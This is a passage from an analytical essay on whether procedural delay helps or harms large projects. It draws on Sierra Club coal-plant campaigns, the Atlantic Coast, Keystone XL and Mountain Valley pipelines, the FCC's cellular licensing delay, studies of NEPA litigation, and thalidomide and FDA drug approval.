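Opponents won some cases on the merits rather than through delay. In Iowa, local groups and a former New York finance official persuaded regulators to cap what a utility could charge its customers for a new plant. The utility had estimated the cost at $1.8 billion, but it cancelled the plant when its shareholders had to cover anything above the cap. In Minnesota, a lawyer, Carol Overland, showed that the estimated cost of the Mesaba plant had risen from $1.18 billion to $2.2 billion, and administrative judges recommended against the contract it needed. Opponents succeeded in both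 cases because they had examined the figures more closely than officials had. Delay may have helped indirectly, by giving costs time to rise and opponents time to notice.

Opponents could also bargain with the threat of delay. In 2007 a group of investors was buying the Texas utility TXU, which planned eleven coal plants. Two national environmental groups agreed to drop their opposition to three of the plants, and the buyers agreed to cancel the other eight. Many local activists thought the deal gave away too much.

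John Thompson of the Clean Air Task Force objected to the whole strategy. His group wanted utilities to build plants that turn coal into gas before burning it, which makes the carbon dioxide easier to capture. He told Orion that if environmentalists stopped every coal plant, this technology would never mature, and China and India would have nothing cleaner to copy. This is the learning-by-doing argument from the previous section. But none of the gasification plants then running or proposed in the United States included carbon capture and storage, so building them would have taught engineers only part of what Thompson wanted them to learn.

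### How many plants the campaign stopped

The campaign's own total rose from 166 plants in April 2012, according to Hertsgaard, to 184 in Sierra Club's *This Is What Winning Looks Like* (2016). The best-documented count starts from a federal list of 151 proposed plants in May 2007. By September 2017, companies had cancelled, abandoned or shelved 110 of them and were operating the other 41, according to Global Energy Monitor's *What happened to the 151 proposed coal plants?*

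Campaigners did not necessarily stop the 110 plants, since many might never have been built anyway. The federal laboratory NETL (2007) warned in the list itself that proposals for power plants are often speculative and that many of these would probably not be built. *Tracking New Coal-Fired Power Plants* (Shuster, 2008) shows how an earlier list turned out. In 2002, companies planned to have more than 36,000 megawatts of new coal capacity running by 2007, but they built only about 4,500 megawatts, or 12%. Some of the rest was delayed and some had been dropped, when the national campaign was only about a year old. Of the capacity that companies cancelled in the first half of 2008, 95% was at the announcement stage.

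Nace's team looked into why 59 projects had stalled or ended during 2007. Regulators, courts or local authorities had rejected 15, and the sponsors had dropped the other 44 themselves. The sponsors blamed rising construction costs, missing finance, lower forecasts of demand, the prospect of carbon rules and competition from renewable power, and only rarely their opponents. These explanations are weak evidence for or against the protesters' influence, because a utility has little to gain from admitting that protesters beat it, and the protesters were partly responsible for some of the problems it blames, such as lenders' reluctance.

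The market did turn against coal plants. A building boom in China raised the price of steel, cement and experienced engineers. The recession that began at the end of 2007 cut demand for electricity, and utilities lowered their forecasts. Then natural gas became cheap because drillers had learned to extract it from shale. Almost nobody in the industry had planned for this. In June 2008 Shuster still expected North American gas production to decline and warned that new gas plants would need imported fuel. Campaigners had not foreseen cheap gas either. They had argued that coal plants would cost too much and that carbon limits were coming, but a national carbon price never came.

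The White Stallion coal plant, proposed in 2008 for the Texas coast, is perhaps the clearest example of delaying a project until the market turned against it. In November 2011, after strong local opposition, the regional river authority refused the plant a water contract. By then gas prices had been falling for two years. When the developers gave up, Courthouse News' *Enviros Applaud Surge in Folding Coal Plant Plans* quoted the Sierra Club as saying that wind and gas had made Texas electricity too cheap for a big new coal plant to compete. The club credited both the local opposition and the low electricity prices.

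Coal plants already under construction mostly survived the same market. The Energy Department counted 28 of them in early 2009, the industry's largest expansion in three decades, while companies in Iowa and Nevada were shelving plants they had not started building.

### Closing plants that already run

Once new proposals stopped coming, the club turned to existing plants. In 2011, the foundation of Michael Bloomberg, then mayor of New York, gave the campaign, now called Beyond Coal, $50 million. Like the finished project in the arithmetic above, an old plant keeps running until it costs more to run than it earns, or until it needs expensive new equipment. Beyond Coal's lawyers therefore argued before state utility commissions, which decide whether a utility can charge customers for such equipment, that other sources of power would be cheaper. The Sierra Club (2016) argues that stopping new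 plants also helped the campaign against old ones, because owners could no longer plan to replace an old coal plant with a new one and had to choose between modernizing and closing.

A case in Oklahoma showed that a court victory can achieve little if it comes too late. In 2015 the state commission rejected a utility's plan to upgrade an old coal plant, then reversed itself under political pressure. The Sierra Club won at the state supreme court in 2018. Grunwald recounts in *Can the war on coal still be won?* that the utility had gone ahead with the upgrades by then, and the commission eventually let it recover the cost from customers. The club later calculated that the plant had earned $1.2 billion less over five years than the utility had forecast.

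Even so, coal capacity on the American grid fell from 328 gigawatts in 2010 to 192 gigawatts in 2022, according to Trachtman and Alder (2024) in *The Effects of Ownership Structure on Coal Plant Retirements in the U.S.* Grunwald reports that by late 2025 utilities had closed or promised to close 390 plants, which would leave fewer than a third of the original fleet.

Drake and York (2021), in *Kicking Ash*, tried to measure how much of this the campaign caused. They studied American coal units, the separate boilers and generators that make up a plant, from January 2008 to September 2016. In that time owners closed 348 units or converted them to gas. They used an accelerated failure time model, which estimates how much each of several factors lengthens or shortens the time until a unit closes.

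On average, a coal unit that Beyond Coal targeted closed 24.4 months earlier than it otherwise would have. Drake and York wrote in The Conversation that such a unit normally runs for 50 to 60 years, so the campaign shortened its life by about 4%. A federal rule on air pollution that crosses state lines shortened the life of each affected unit by about 21 months, but its total effect was larger because it affected far more units. Units in regions that used a lot of renewable power closed about 15 months earlier.

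Drake and York were surprised to find no significant effect from the level of gas prices, but they did find that steadier prices brought closures forward. This fits the option theory, since a utility that switches from coal to gas makes a long commitment and has less reason to hesitate when the price is predictable.

Other researchers give gas prices the main role. CleanTechnica's *Researchers Point Finger At Natural Gas Prices For Coal's Decline* (2018) reports on work by Harrison Fell and a colleague, who examined the fall in coal's share of American power from about 50% in 2008 to about 30% in 2013. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. A utility can respond to cheap gas within days by running a coal unit for fewer hours, and may still keep the unit open for years. Gas prices also tend to move together across much of the country, which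 may make their effect hard to detect when researchers compare units.

The estimate for Beyond Coal also has a weakness, because the campaign chose its targets and went first for the least efficient plants. Drake and York adjusted for other pressures on each unit, but campaigners who had spent years reading utilities' accounts probably knew things about a plant's prospects that are not in any dataset. If they picked plants that were about to close anyway, part of the two years reflects their skill at choosing targets. Trachtman and Alder also point out that the campaign succeeded partly because it could show that coal cost more than the alternatives. We therefore cannot tell from an estimate that holds gas prices constant what the campaign would have achieved if gas had stayed expensive.

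Two years is still a large effect for an activist campaign. *Coal-Fired Power Plant Retirements in the U.S.* (Davis, Holladay and Sims, 2021) estimates that a tax of $51 per ton of carbon would also bring retirements forward by about two years, but a tax would reach every plant and cut the output of those that stayed open. Drake and York estimate that surviving coal units replaced 40% of the power that closed units had supplied. The other 60% was no longer generated from coal, which reduced carbon dioxide emissions by 104 to 178 million tons a year.

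None of this is strong evidence about plants that companies never built. The owner of an existing unit compares its income with its running costs, while the sponsor of a new one has to recover the whole cost of construction, and delay affects that second calculation. Drake and York's data included no proposed plants, so their figure of two years could be far too low or far too high for the earlier campaign.

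The gap matters because unbuilt plants may account for most of the campaign's effect. Stopping one plant that would have run for 50 years removes as many years of operation as about 25 targeted closures, at two years each. If only one in ten of the 184 plants on the club's list would otherwise have opened, that is about 18 plants and some 900 years of operation. The 190 closures that the club claimed by 2016 add up to about 380 years, if each plant counts as one unit. If none of the 184 would have opened, the 900 years fall to zero. The one-in-ten share is an assumption, and nobody has a good estimate to replace it.

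### Coal's reprieve

The market has since moved back toward coal, and so has the federal government. Utilities expect AI data centers to need much more electricity. According to The Daily Climate's *Coal plants delay closures as demand for electricity rises*, the owners of several large plants, including Bowen in Georgia, are reconsidering when to close them.

The Energy Department has gone further, using emergency powers to order plants to stay open. The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close in May 2025, but its owner has had to keep it running. On December 30, 2025, the department issued an order for a unit of the Craig plant in Colorado that was due to close the next day and had already been shut down by a valve failure, according to *Groups Take Trump Administration to Court Over Illegal Craig Coal Plant Extension*. Earthjustice's *Powering the AI Race* counts six utilities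 whose plans to close plants the government has overridden since early 2025.

These orders also use procedural delay, in this case to postpone a closure. The Craig order lasted 90 days, could be renewed by the department, and did not settle whether the unit should ever close. Supporters of coal can hope, as the Sierra Club once did, that prices will have moved in their favor by the time the orders run out. Opponents call the emergency a pretext. In CleanTechnica's *In Court, Sierra Club & Earthjustice Argue Against the Illegal Coal Plant* (2026), they point out that the latest capacity auction in Campbell's region brought in 5.6 gigawatts of new capacity, more than half of it solar. Keeping a plant open can also be expensive. The owner of the Schahfer plant in Indiana estimated in 2024 that running it past 2025 would cost more than $1 billion, according to Earthjustice's *Environmental, Consumer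 Groups Challenge Trump's Unlawful Coal Plant Extensions*.

The reprieve covers only existing plants. Utilities are not reviving the proposals they dropped in the 2000s, and Grunwald notes that the last new American coal plant opened about twelve years ago. So the campaign's early victories, over proposed plants, have lasted better than its later ones, over existing plants. Until a plant shuts, a government can change its closing date with a letter, but reviving a dropped proposal would require a new site, new permits and new lenders.

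The same demand has led utilities to propose about 200 new gas plants. Beyond Coal is contesting many of them, often arguing that the forecasts are too high. In Minnesota it worked with regulators to get the utility Xcel to put off all but one small gas plant and build more wind, solar and storage. If AI needs less power than utilities expect, this delay will look wise, as it did with coal after 2008. Otherwise, it will have kept old coal plants running longer.

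### Three pipelines

Three American pipelines faced long legal campaigns in the same years and ended differently.

| Pipeline | Estimated cost, early and late | Progress when the outcome was decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Coast (gas) | $4.5–5 billion, then $8 billion | Small part laid | Owners cancelled it in July 2020 |
| Keystone XL (oil) | $5.4 billion, then about $8 billion | Less than a tenth built | President revoked its permit in January 2021 |
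| Mountain Valley (gas) | $3.5 billion, then nearly $8 billion | Most of the pipe laid | Opened in June 2024 |

Dominion Energy and Duke Energy planned the Atlantic Coast Pipeline to carry gas 600 miles from West Virginia to North Carolina. Opponents challenged one permit after another, and federal judges cancelled several. On June 15, 2020, the companies won at the Supreme Court, which held that the Forest Service could let the pipeline pass under the Appalachian Trail. Twenty days later they cancelled the project. The ruling had restored one approval, but others were still missing. The companies said lawsuits had delayed the opening by nearly three and a half years. They also cited the new risk created when a Montana judge struck down the general permit that pipelines use to cross streams. The estimated cost had grown much faster than the 5% a year in the example above.

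The pipeline had probably lost value as well. In the spring of 2020, Virginia passed a law requiring Dominion to stop selling carbon-emitting power by 2045, and the pandemic had cut energy use. Dominion maintained that its customers still needed the gas, but it announced the sale of most of its gas transmission business on the day it gave up the pipeline. On the original schedule, the pipeline would have opened in late 2018, before any of this happened. Companies rarely abandon working pipelines, so the delay made the difference, though the changed market helped.

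The Keystone XL pipeline, which would have carried oil from Alberta to Nebraska, is a poorer fit for the theory. Its owner, now called TC Energy, applied for a permit in 2008. Oil sold for more than $90 a barrel for much of the wait, but for less than $50 when President Obama refused the permit in 2015. The company still wanted to build, and accepted a permit from President Trump in 2017. In November 2018 the Montana judge who later struck down the stream permit stopped work until the government improved its environmental review. Major construction started only in 2020, and President Biden revoked the permit on his first day in office. Opponents had held the pipeline up until the presidency changed hands, and oil prices mattered less. If the company had spent 2019 laying pipe, revoking the permit would have stranded a much larger investment.

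The Mountain Valley Pipeline carries gas 303 miles from West Virginia into Virginia. Its owners started building in 2018 and had laid most of the pipe before judges cancelled its permits to cross streams and a national forest. The cost more than doubled. Judged as a whole, the project was no longer worth building, but the owners had only the remainder left to pay for, and they kept going. In June 2023 Congress approved the outstanding permits and barred courts from reviewing them, in a law that also raised the federal debt limit. Gas began to flow a year later, more than five years behind schedule.

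Three cases cannot prove a rule, and Mountain Valley also had the support of a powerful senator, Joe Manchin of West Virginia. But Manchin could more easily ask Congress to let a company finish a pipeline than to approve a new one, and that advantage also depended on how much pipe was already in the ground.

### Telling delay apart from the market

People often ask whether campaigners or cheap gas stopped the coal plants. In the worked example, both were needed. The delay added $0.79 billion to the plant's cost, the market took $0.60 billion off its value, and the plant would have gone ahead if either had not happened. It is therefore correct to say that the delay or the market stopped the plant, but wrong to deny that the other did too.

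Campaigners should credit delay with stopping a project only if the company would have committed to it before the market turned, had officials approved it on a normal schedule. That is almost certainly true of Atlantic Coast. It is less clear for White Stallion, because gas prices began to fall within about a year of the proposal, when even a fast-moving developer would have spent little. It is probably not true of the many coal plants that never got beyond an announcement.

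To learn whether delay caused projects to fail across a large group, researchers would need similar projects that faced the same market without the delay. These are hard to find because the Sierra Club set out to oppose every plant. But its campaign was mostly Midwestern before 2006, so researchers could compare early proposals there with those in other regions if they accounted for differences in local power prices. They could also use the federal appeals courts, which assign judges to cases more or less at random, so two similar projects can face delays of different lengths for reasons unrelated to their finances. If projects assigned slower or stricter judges failed more often, the delay caused the difference.

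Such a study would also need each project's expected profit when the lawsuit began, since delay should hurt projects with thin margins and little money spent the most. Bennon and Wilson's data on 355 projects show which were sued and which opened, but that isn't enough to tell whether a lawsuit ruined a good project or a weak one failed for other reasons while the lawsuit was pending. Companies seldom publish their margins. Utilities are a partial exception because they have to defend their cost estimates before state commissions, and the records of those hearings are probably the best place to start.

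## The argument that delay costs more than it saves

Critics of procedural delay start from a point that is also part of the option models: holding a project back is itself a decision, with consequences while it lasts. An unthinned forest keeps building up fuel for a fire, and an old power plant keeps running because its replacement is in court. Officials seldom answer for such losses because the people who bear them are hard to identify. A neighbor who dislikes a wind farm will come to the hearing, but the thousands of customers whose bills would have been slightly lower don't know about it. People make the same complaint about slow drug approval, which harms patients, and about nuclear plants that lost out to coal.

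Critics also argue that procedure stops good projects as easily as bad ones. Under NEPA, a judge checks whether the agency studied a project properly, so an omission can delay a solar farm as easily as a coal mine. Judge Henderson of the federal appeals court in Washington made this charge in June 2025, in a case about a branch of the Mountain Valley Pipeline. She wrote that environmental groups rarely win but still benefit because "delay is the coin of the realm," as reproduced by the property-law blog inversecondemnation (2025). Some developers give up, she added, and many more never enter the market.

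### The cellular telephone

Economists have estimated the cost of one long delay, the licensing of cellular telephones in the United States. Earlier car phones used a single powerful transmitter with a range of about 50 miles, so each channel could carry only one call at a time across a whole city. New Yorkers waited years for the service. AT&T's engineers proposed dividing a city into small cells with weak transmitters, so that callers a few miles apart could use the same channel at once.

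Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* describes what happened next. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allots radio frequencies, opened an inquiry into moving some television channels to mobile radio. It approved the move in 1970, and AT&T submitted its design in December 1971. Broadcasters opposed losing the channels. Private radio users wanted the frequencies for themselves, and Motorola, their main supplier, generally took their side. Small radio-telephone companies feared AT&T would put them out of business.

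The FCC rewrote its plan in 1974 and again in 1975. The small companies sued and lost in 1976, but the judges warned that allowing only one operator per city would lead to hearings and appeals almost everywhere. In 1975 AT&T applied to run a trial in Chicago, and it got permission in 1977, after Motorola and the small companies had objected. In 1982 the FCC settled on two operators per city, and the first commercial service opened in Chicago in October 1983.

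Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, blames the FCC's indecision for delaying cellular telephone service in the United States by seven to ten years, while Scandinavia and Japan already had it. To calculate what American consumers lost, Hausman treats an unavailable product as one priced so high that nobody buys it. He uses sales data to estimate the virtual price, which is the price at which demand would fall to zero. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, buyers' total gain from the product is half the difference between the virtual price and the actual price, multiplied by the number of buyers.

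He applies this to voicemail, which local telephone companies began selling in 1990, after the FCC and a court order had kept it off the market for five to seven years. By his figures, it cost about $8 a month and the virtual price was about $13, so the average subscriber gained about $2.50 a month, or $30 a year. The 16 million subscribers together gained about $480 million a year.

A year's delay loses all of that. On the same figures, a tax of $1 a month would cost subscribers about $173 million a year, and the government would collect about $154 million of it. Keeping a popular product off the market is therefore much more wasteful than making it somewhat more expensive.

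The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of demand. A straight line leaves out customers who would pay a very high price. A curve that Hausman fitted to the voicemail data gives $1.27 billion a year instead of $480 million. For cellular service, he used prices and subscriber numbers from the 30 largest metropolitan areas and found that a 10% rise in price cut subscriptions by only about 5%. By 1994 consumers were gaining between $24 billion and $50 billion a year. The upper figure also depends on his choice to stop counting at the 1985 price, because with demand this insensitive to price, the area under the curve is infinite.

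Hausman then estimated the loss for 1983 as if the service had already existed for ten years. Assuming a higher price than in 1994 and half the demand, he arrived at $16.7 billion in 1994 dollars. He put the loss from the whole delay at close to $100 billion. In 1991, Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had estimated the loss at about $85 billion, assuming a ten-year delay. Kwerel and Williams, who worked for the FCC, cite the 1991 figure as more than $86 billion in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*.

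The delay was probably a little shorter than ten years. AT&T told Congress in 1979 that it would need two years from a construction permit to first service. If the FCC had licensed the 1971 design at once, service could have begun around 1974, nine years earlier than it did.

The delay also led to some competition, with two companies serving each city instead of one. Customers spent about $24 billion on cellular service in 1996, the year a new generation of mobile services reached the market. If a monopolist would have charged a tenth more, the second company saved customers at most $2.4 billion a year, or about $31 billion over 13 years. That is well below the estimated loss, and the FCC could probably have licensed two companies much earlier.

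The cellular case is unusually favorable to critics of delay. The dispute was mainly about who would get the frequencies, so waiting was unlikely to reveal an irreversible danger. The product was also a huge success. Hausman, who testified for local telephone companies in an FCC proceeding, mentions that AT&T's Picturephone failed. Delaying that product by ten years would have cost consumers almost nothing, and a fair average of the cost of regulatory delay would have to include such failures.

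### How long lawsuits hold projects up

The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, the source of the most widely quoted figures on environmental lawsuits, covers 387 appeals cases. Agencies won about 80% of them, and an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of an environmental review and the end of the appeal. Public land projects accounted for 37% of the cases, nearly half of them about forest management, and energy projects for 29%. The institute says lawsuits delayed fossil fuel and clean energy projects by 3.9 years on average, although agencies won 71% of the energy cases. Ten groups brought two-thirds of the forest cases and won 23% of theirs.

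A year later, the Breakthrough Institute added trial court rulings in *The Procedural Hangover*, which covers more than 1,400 cases. The median project spent one year and seven months in court. In 26% of rulings, judges found a legal flaw and ordered the agency to fix it. The companion website, *Navigating NEPA*, gives a median of 2.5 years from final approval to final ruling.

These figures measure how long a project was exposed to a lawsuit, which is longer than the lawsuit delayed it. In one of the critics' own examples, from the Breakthrough Institute's *NEPA Nightmares II*, three environmental groups sued over the North Sky River wind farm in California in April 2012 and lost their appeal in May 2015. The wind farm opened on schedule in December 2012, but a count of time in court would include all three years of litigation.

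The institute's main example is the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of a California national forest to reduce wildfire risk. The group Conservation Congress sued in September 2013 to protect the northern spotted owl, and the case lasted until June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned over the entire site. The institute concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the fire.

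A judge halted the project because the Forest Service's review was inadequate, but the halt lasted only from February 2017 to March 2018, about 13 of the case's 69 months. No court order blocked the project in the two years before the fire. The Forest Service may have held off because it risked losing the appeal, but it may also have been short of staff or money.

Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025) make the same objection to the 3.9-year figure in *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, published in the Environmental Law Institute's journal. The four law-school academics point out that the Breakthrough Institute looked only at appeals and ignored whether a judge had stopped work. They also argue that few wind and solar projects face such suits, since opponents challenged about 3% of wind projects and less than 1% of solar projects under federal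 environmental law between 2010 and 2021. Two of the four had worked as government lawyers on some of the cases in the article.

Bennon and Wilson found that opponents had sued over nearly two-thirds of solar projects, but they counted only projects that needed a full environmental impact statement. Most solar farms stand on private land and need no federal review, so they appear only in the academics' total, and the two results are consistent. Bennon and Wilson's figure is more relevant to a solar farm planned on federal desert, and the academics' figure to one planned on a Texas ranch.

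A similar mismatch affects the finding in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) that opponents challenged only one environmental review in 450. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports permitting reform, accepts the data but rejects the conclusion that lawsuits are a minor problem. Most federal reviews are short forms for routine actions that nobody would sue over. Full environmental impact statements are rare, but the Breakthrough Institute found that they accounted for 37% of trial court rulings and 42% of appeals court rulings in NEPA cases.

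Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* comes closest to measuring the delay, because it compares how long sued and unsued projects took to open. Of 48 wind and solar projects with full environmental impact statements, opponents sued over 20. Lawsuits caused or contributed to the end of three renewable projects and seriously delayed six more. Yet sued projects took an average of 41.2 months to go from approval to operation, compared with 40.9 months for the others.

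The two averages are close partly because the differences for wind and solar projects cancel out. Wind projects that were sued took about 16 months longer than other wind projects, while solar projects that were sued opened about 15 months sooner than the rest. A lawsuit is unlikely to speed up a solar farm, so the projects probably differed in other ways. The averages also leave out projects that were never built. The researchers considered their sample too small for statistical analysis.

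| Study | What it covers | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Institute, 2024 | 387 appeals cases | 4.2 years on average from review to end of appeal | Cases that ended in trial courts; whether work stopped |
| Breakthrough Institute, 2025 | More than 1,400 trial and appeals cases | Median of 1 year 7 months in court | Projects nobody sued over; many settlements |
| Ruple and Race | 1,499 court opinions | One review in 450 challenged | Separate rates for large and routine projects |
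| Adelman and colleagues | Wind and solar projects, 2010–2021 | About 3% of wind and under 1% of solar sued | Most suits in state and local courts |
| Resources for the Future | Renewable projects with a federal review | 20 of 48 wind and solar projects with full statements sued | Enough projects for a statistical test |

Adelman and colleagues attribute most delay to other causes. In a survey of developers, more than 70% of solar companies and 65% of wind companies named grid connection as the leading cause of delays longer than six months. Only 12% to 16% named environmental restrictions. Staffing also affects how long permits take. In 2012, federal offices in Buffalo, Wyoming, and Miles City, Montana, took more than 300 days to process an oil or gas drilling permit, while the office in Anchorage took 37 days under the same law. This is good evidence that agencies could work faster without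 a change in the law, but it doesn't show that lawsuits don't harm the projects that face them.

### Whether a lost suit was worthless

The Breakthrough Institute concludes from plaintiffs' low success rate that most suits achieve nothing except delay. Eric Biber, a legal scholar, rejected this inference in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA*. The government wins most suits under any statute because judges tend to defer to it, so an 80% success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate in other kinds of cases. The rate also depends on which cases the two sides settle. Suppose opponents file 100 suits, of which 30 concern a serious defect. If the agency settles 20 of those by correcting its review, and plaintiffs win only the other ten, they lose nearly 90% of the 80 rulings even though 30% of their suits were justified.

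In Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), Biber pointed out that planners' fear of a lawsuit may make a project better or worse even if nobody sues. Adelman and Glicksman found that how strictly courts review agencies depends on the interaction between the judges' politics and the sitting president's.

Some plaintiffs lose in court and still change the project. At Panoche Valley in California, a solar developer won in trial court but agreed to shrink its project before environmental groups could appeal. According to Resources for the Future, the developer feared further delay or a defeat that would kill the project. This example supports both sides of the argument. The groups got a concession that no judge had ordered, but they got it because delay was expensive, and delay would have been just as expensive if their legal claims had been weak.

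A low success rate still matters when weighing the benefits of lawsuits against the harm from delay. Suppose every suit delays a project by the same amount, only successful suits improve anything, and 26% succeed. For the suits to do more good than harm, the average improvement must be worth nearly four times the harm from one delay. That ratio is lower if the fear of lawsuits improves other projects, and higher if it keeps good projects from being proposed.

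*Permitting, Litigation Risk, and Energy Infrastructure Investment* (Liu, 2025) models where renewable energy developers choose to apply for a grid connection and infers the permitting costs that would explain their choices. The average cost, which critics often cite, was $5.5 million per project, or 14% of expected net profit. The median was 6%, but for one project in ten the cost was more than 40%. Local zoning rules were the largest part of the average cost, at $2.29 million, and a history of lawsuits in the area added about $0.67 million. These are costs to developers, and Liu did not estimate the value of what the permits protect.

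Liu also found that lawsuits can help later projects. A history of suits in a location reduced new applications by 4%, but an appeals ruling that set a precedent raised them by 9% because it clarified what the law requires. Officials reviewing wetland permits took about 206 days longer after a court ruled against a permit, but about 14 days less than usual if that ruling set a precedent. The parties to a suit pay the legal costs of setting a precedent that later developers benefit from for free. Liu therefore estimates that letting developers recover 20% of their appeal costs would increase the number of projects by 6.1%, compared with 3.4% for cutting permitting costs by 20%.

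### Seven County and the limits on lawsuits

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court reversed an appeals court decision that cancelled the approval of the Utah oil railway. Adelman and colleagues note that no party had told the appeals court that cancelling the approval would be disruptive, so the railway's side had not used one of the usual arguments for leaving an approval in place.

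In its May 2025 ruling, the Supreme Court held that NEPA did not require the federal board that regulates railways to study the effects of separate projects that it does not regulate, such as the drilling and refining at either end of the line. It also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study and in how much depth. All eight participating justices agreed on the outcome, but three gave a narrower reason, that the board had no power to reject a railway because of what other companies would do with the oil.

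The ruling limits delay by making judges less likely to cancel approvals. It also stops opponents from winning simply by naming a distant effect that the agency left out, and it gives agencies less reason to write thousands of pages to protect themselves in court. But the ruling does not prevent anyone from suing or make judges work faster. It covers only one law, and Conservation Congress had also sued over the Smokey Project under the Endangered Species Act and a forest management law. The ruling does not affect zoning, the largest cost in Liu's estimate.

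NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 32 appeals court decisions on NEPA in 2025. Agencies won 22 outright, lost three and had mixed results in six. That is no better than their earlier record, but judges decided some of these cases before the ruling. If the ruling discourages the weakest suits, agencies' success rate may not rise.

Congress has sometimes acted more directly, as when it ended the suits over the Mountain Valley Pipeline. Bills introduced in 2023 and 2024 would have shortened the deadline for suing, normally six years, to five months, 120 days or 60 days. Resources for the Future found that plaintiffs had filed 22 of 27 federal suits over renewable projects within 120 days of the decision, so the five-month and 120-day limits would have made little difference. Filing deadlines mainly reassure lenders that no late suit will appear.

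Shorter reviews may even lead to more suits. In 2010 and 2011 the Interior Department rushed renewable projects through review to meet a deadline for federal loan guarantees, and opponents sued over ten solar and three wind projects, alleging inadequate studies and too little consultation with tribes. The department's Bureau of Land Management, which runs much of the federal land in the West, carried out these reviews. Resources for the Future found no new suits against the bureau's renewable energy reviews between early 2014 and the end of 2023, although opponents sued over some projects that other agencies had approved. Plaintiffs may have given up on suing the bureau after losing so often, but developers may also have learned to choose less sensitive sites and negotiate earlier. Trial courts usually ruled within about a year, and an appeal typically added at least two more years, so faster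 appeals would shorten the wait more than an earlier filing deadline.

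## Whether the time gained is used to learn

Faster appeals would make delay less burdensome, but the delay could still achieve nothing. The option value of waiting comes from what people learn in the meantime, so a pause is hard to justify unless it has a task, someone responsible for the task, and an exit condition. Five American cases show how much each of these matters. Four of the pauses ended, the shortest after seven months and the longest after more than three years, while California's has lasted half a century.

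| Case | Dates | Task | Who had to do it | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide review | 1960–62 | Show that the drug was safe | The manufacturer | Adequate evidence of safety |
| Recombinant DNA halt | 1974–75 | Assess hazards, design containment | Biologists | An international conference |
| Television licensing freeze | 1948–52 | Redraw the map of channels | Federal regulators | A new channel plan |
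| Pathogen research pause | 2014–17 | Weigh risks against benefits | Federal advisers | A new review policy |
| California nuclear moratorium | 1976–present | Find a way to dispose of waste | The federal government | A state finding that a method exists |

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell of Cincinnati applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Germans could already buy it without a prescription. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier. The law then required a company to show only that a drug was safe, and it gave the agency 60 days to respond. If the agency did not respond in time, the drug went on sale automatically, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains. But if the reviewer told the company its application was incomplete, the company had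 to resubmit it, and a new 60 days began.

Kelsey restarted the review clock several times. Merrell had sent testimonials and references to the drug's use abroad, according to the FDA historian John Swann in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). Kelsey wanted evidence on long-term toxicity, because people often take sedatives for a long time. In December 1960 she read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose long-term patients had pain in their arms and legs, according to Upworthy Science. She asked about nerve damage, and later about the effect on a fetus. Merrell had five tons of the drug in American warehouses and pressed for a decision. Warsh (2018) points out that Kelsey resisted together with a team of chemists and pharmacologists.

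In November 1961 a Hamburg pediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and the German manufacturer withdrew the drug. Merrell dropped its U.S. application four months later. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the number in the United States at about 17, born to mothers who had received trial samples from American doctors or obtained the drug overseas.

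Kelsey had to give a reason for each extension, and if she had run out of reasons, thalidomide would have gone on sale. The evidence that settled the matter came from pregnant women in countries that had not waited, not from the evidence she had asked the company for. If every country had held the drug back, more laboratory tests might not have revealed the danger, because rats and mice are much less sensitive to it than people are. The delay did patients little harm, since they could take other sedatives.

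### What slower drug approval cost

Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove a drug effective as well as safe. The law also ended automatic approval, so the FDA no longer needed a reason every 60 days to keep a drug off the market. Peltzman (1973) tried to calculate the law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Companies introduced an average of 44 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1959 to 1962, and 17 a year from 1963 to 1966.

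Peltzman estimated the value of the missing drugs from what buyers had been willing to pay for new ones, as Hausman later did for cellular telephones, and checked the result against experts' ratings. He found that patients lost far more in useful drugs than they saved on useless ones, and that the net effect equaled a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases. *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of him in the libertarian magazine Reason, puts the net cost in avoidable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year and reports his finding that the law had not reduced the proportion of ineffective drugs.

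The economist Milton Friedman publicized these results in Newsweek, but officials and legislators were unpersuaded. A 1977 essay that the Cato Institute has republished calls the reception of such studies "exceedingly chilly." Economists also disputed the method, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal.

The method assumes that what buyers pay for a product reflects what it does for them. This is reasonable for a telephone but weaker for a drug, because the doctor chooses it, an insurer may pay, and many patients would have recovered anyway. If doctors often overrated new drugs, Peltzman's demand curve would overstate what patients lost.

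Peltzman may also have blamed the law for a decline that had other causes. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States, but it also fell about threefold in Britain, which had not passed such a law. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation accounts for a further halving, which is still a large effect.

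A third reply is that his estimate leaves out the value of preventing a rare disaster. If the new law prevented one thalidomide-sized disaster, with 10,000 victims, every ten years, a net cost of $350 million a year would come to $350,000 per victim, or close to $3 million in today's money. Many people would accept that price. But Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old law, so that disaster is weak evidence of how many others the new law would prevent.

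Part of the wait for FDA approval produced no knowledge, because applications were waiting for someone to read them. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, and approval times fell by roughly half over the following decade. This is the easiest part of the delay to condemn, because nobody was testing anything. Clinical trials also take time, but patients and doctors learn from the results.

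### Recombinant DNA

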